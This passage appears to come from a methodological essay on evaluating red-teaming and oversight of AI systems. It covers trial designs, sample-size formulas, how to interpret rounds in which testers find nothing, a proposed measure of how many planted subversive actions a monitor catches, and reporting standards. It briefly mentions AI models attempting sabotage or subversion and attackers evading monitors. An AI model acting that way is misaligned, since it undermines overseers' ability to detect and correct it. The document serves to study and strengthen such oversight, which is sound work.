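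Evaluators then compare detection at a fixed false-positive rate. They can set each monitor's threshold so that it flags, say, 2% of the same harmless traffic. Since they can't set a human reviewer's threshold directly, they can ask reviewers to rate how suspicious each case looks, then choose the cut-off that flags 2% of the harmless cases. It takes about 3,000 harmless cases to measure a 2% rate to within half a percentage point.

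Evaluators should repeat the scoring at several delays, perhaps a day, a month and three months after the last exercise. The delays matter mostly for people, because an automated monitor doesn't change unless someone updates it. Each round of scoring needs different attacks, because reviewers may remember the ones they have seen. Dividing the hidden set of attacks at random beforehand should keep the portions about equally hard.

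Scoring a team means giving it a planted test, so even the untested group will get some testing. Scoring different teams at each delay would limit this problem but would require more teams.

### Starting teams at different times

Organisations that don't want to leave a group out of the programme could use a stepped wedge trial, in which every group eventually gets the programme but starts at a randomly chosen time. *The stepped wedge trial design* (Brown and Lilford, 2006) describes this design as particularly relevant when people expect a programme to do more good than harm, or when an organisation can't introduce it everywhere at once.

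Suppose a company has twelve review teams. None is red-teamed in the first quarter, and three randomly chosen teams start in each quarter after that. In the second quarter, evaluators can compare the three teams that have started with the nine that are waiting. By the fifth quarter all twelve have started, so no waiting teams are left for comparison.

Evaluators can also compare each team with its own earlier results, but anything else that changes over time can distort the comparison. If a new AI model makes faults easier to spot in the third quarter, every team will improve, and a simple before-and-after comparison would attribute the improvement to the programme. *Five questions to consider before conducting a stepped wedge trial* (Hargreaves, Copas and colleagues, 2015) considers it essential to control for such trends. It also recommends reporting the comparison between teams within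 each period alongside the overall result.

Hargreaves and colleagues warn that even with a staggered start, making some groups wait can't be justified if nobody doubts the benefit and the main purpose is to measure the effect. They find the design most convincing when the programme would be introduced gradually anyway. That may well be the case for red-teaming, because a company with only a few skilled testers can't start everywhere at once.

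Teams stay in the programme once they join, so the design can show whether the benefit grows or shrinks as exercises continue, but not how long it would last if the exercises stopped.

### How many attacks the trial needs

The number of attacks depends mainly on how small an improvement the evaluators want to detect. For two groups with detection rates *p₁* and *p₂*, Naqvi, Divvi and colleagues (2026), in *Sample size determination across study designs in health professions education research*, give this formula for the number needed in each:

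n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 corresponds to a 5% significance level and the 0.84 to 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of a significant result if the improvement is real. For a rise from 70% to 80%, the formula gives about 291 planted attacks in each group. A common variant, which pools the two rates when testing for significance, gives about 293. With only 100 attacks in each group, the trial would miss a real improvement of this size more than 60% of the time.

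These figures assume that the attacks are independent, but attacks by the same tester tend to resemble each other. If a monitor misses one, it will more often miss the others. The usual correction multiplies the sample by a design effect:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

where *m* is the number of attacks per tester and *ρ* is the correlation between the results of one tester's attacks. With ten attacks each and a correlation of 0.1, the design effect is 1.9. The trial then needs about 557 attacks per group, from 56 testers.

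| Improvement to detect | Attacks per tester | Correlation | Attacks per group | Testers per group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% to 80% | 1 | none | 293 | 293 |
| 70% to 80% | 10 | 0.1 | 557 | 56 |
| 70% to 80% | 25 | 0.1 | 996 | 40 |
| 70% to 75% | 10 | 0.1 | 2,376 | 238 |

Asking each tester for 25 attacks instead of 10 nearly doubles the total number of attacks but reduces the number of testers needed by only 16. Rutterford, Copas and Eldridge (2015), in *Methods for sample size determination in cluster randomized trials*, caution that the assumptions behind a simple design effect may not hold. In a bounty programme, for instance, a few people may supply most of the attacks, and the evaluators would then need more testers.

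Monitors make the trial easier because evaluators can run every attack against every copy. Suppose 15% of attacks get past only the worse of two copies, and another 5% get past only the better one. Their detection rates still differ by ten percentage points, but a test on these matched results needs only about 155 independent attacks in total. That would be enough to compare the two copies, but judging the programme would still require several copies in each group.

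The number of review teams may be the hardest limit on a trial with people. Reviewers on the same team share training and habits, so their results are correlated. *Sample size calculations for cluster randomised controlled trials* (Hemming, Girling and colleagues, 2011) shows that a fixed number of groups may limit a trial's power, however many cases each group handles. If results within a team have a correlation of 0.05, evaluators would need at least 15 teams in each arm to detect the rise from 70% to 80%, even with unlimited planted cases. With 50 cases per team, they would need 21. Few developers are likely to have that many teams, so a convincing trial would probably need several organisations.

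The requirement rises again if evaluators compare three groups and test all three pairs. Dividing the 5% significance level equally among the three tests raises the basic figure from 293 to about 391. Evaluators could avoid this increase by choosing one main comparison in advance, such as frequent red-teaming against no red-teaming.

### What it means when testers find nothing

Attacks can still have a meaningful success rate even if none succeed in a red-team round. If every attempt has the same independent chance *p* of succeeding, the chance that all *n* attempts fail is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. This falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*, which is the 95% upper limit on the success rate. After 300 failed attempts, the true success rate could still be as high as 1%, so about 100 of 10,000 similar attempts could succeed.

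Human red-teaming usually violates the assumption behind this rule, because testers learn from each attempt and change the next one. A tester who has failed 300 times may be much closer to succeeding than when they began. Kaur therefore counts an adaptive campaign as one trial, however many attempts it contains. A further campaign counts as a separate trial only if it starts from scratch, with a different tester or at least nothing carried over from the previous campaign.

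That makes the evidence much weaker. If five independent campaigns all fail, the 95% upper limit on the chance that a similar campaign would succeed is 45%. With ten failed campaigns, the limit is still 26%. These limits are exact, because the 3/*n* approximation is poor for such small numbers.

The testers' skill also matters, since an unskilled team would find no problems in almost any system. Kaur suggests measuring how often the same procedure succeeds against a reference system known to have the problem. In oversight, this could be a monitor that the developer has deliberately weakened. Suppose a campaign would beat a weak monitor 90% of the time and a strong one 10% of the time. If it fails once against the monitor being tested, the odds that this monitor is strong become nine times higher. If it would beat the strong one 85% of the time, a failure raises those odds by only 50%. In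 practice, the success rate against an acceptable monitor would be difficult to estimate.

### A proposed measure of oversight

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (March 2026) proposes a measure that such a trial could use: the percentage of planted subversive actions that a developer's oversight catches in a sealed copy of its research environment. The paper rates the measure's feasibility as low to moderate and does not include it among its recommended starting points for companies.

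The paper also lists some limits. The measure can't show whether a model would attempt sabotage without being told to, and the sealed environment may be unrealistic enough to change the model's behaviour. Developers might publish their results only when they are good.

The proposal also doesn't require a false-positive rate, so a developer could improve its score by flagging more of everything. The attacking model will change over the years too, and a better attacker could lower the score even if oversight had improved. Running one older attacker in every round, alongside the newest, would help to separate changes in oversight from changes in the attacker.

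The paper also proposes measures taken from real work. One is the share of AI-generated outputs with defects, broken down by how much review the outputs received, along with when each defect was found. Another is the number of real subversion attempts, though this count includes only those that someone detected. If the share of planted actions caught rises over several years but serious defects reach production as often as before, the developer should doubt that the higher score carries over to ordinary work.

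### What a red-team report should state

Most organisations will never run a randomised trial, but they could report their exercises in enough detail for others to compare them. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (2025) points out that red teams in computer security agree the scope, rules and reporting requirements with the host organisation beforehand, and finds less commitment to such coordination in AI red-teaming.

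| Subject | What the report should state |
|---|---|
| Access | What testers could see and change, including whether they learned which attempts the monitor flagged |
| Hours | Total hours, hours per tester, and whether these come from logs or estimates |
| Attempts | The exact number of attempts, successes and independent testers, and what counts as one attempt |
| Incentives | Pay and bonuses, including rewards for partial success |
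| Versions | The monitor and its threshold, the model it watched, and any changes during the round |
| False-positive rate | The rate at the same threshold, and the harmless traffic used to measure it |
| Fresh attacks | The share of attacks that were fresh, with separate detection rates for fresh and old ones |
| Instructions | What testers were asked to look for, and which subjects were out of scope |
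| Judging | Who decided whether an attack worked, and how often they were wrong on each system |

Current reports often omit basic counts. In a preliminary review of nine public documents on leading models, Kaur found only one result that gave the exact numbers of both harmful outcomes and trials. The unit counted also matters. For Claude 2, Anthropic sampled five responses to each of 328 prompts and reported problems with four of the prompts. Readers can't calculate from this the share of responses that caused a problem, which is closer to what users experience than the share of prompts.

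Developers can publish most of this without revealing how an attack worked. If the instructions are too sensitive to release in full, *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* recommends describing their main features, such as the type of harm they specified and whether they included examples.
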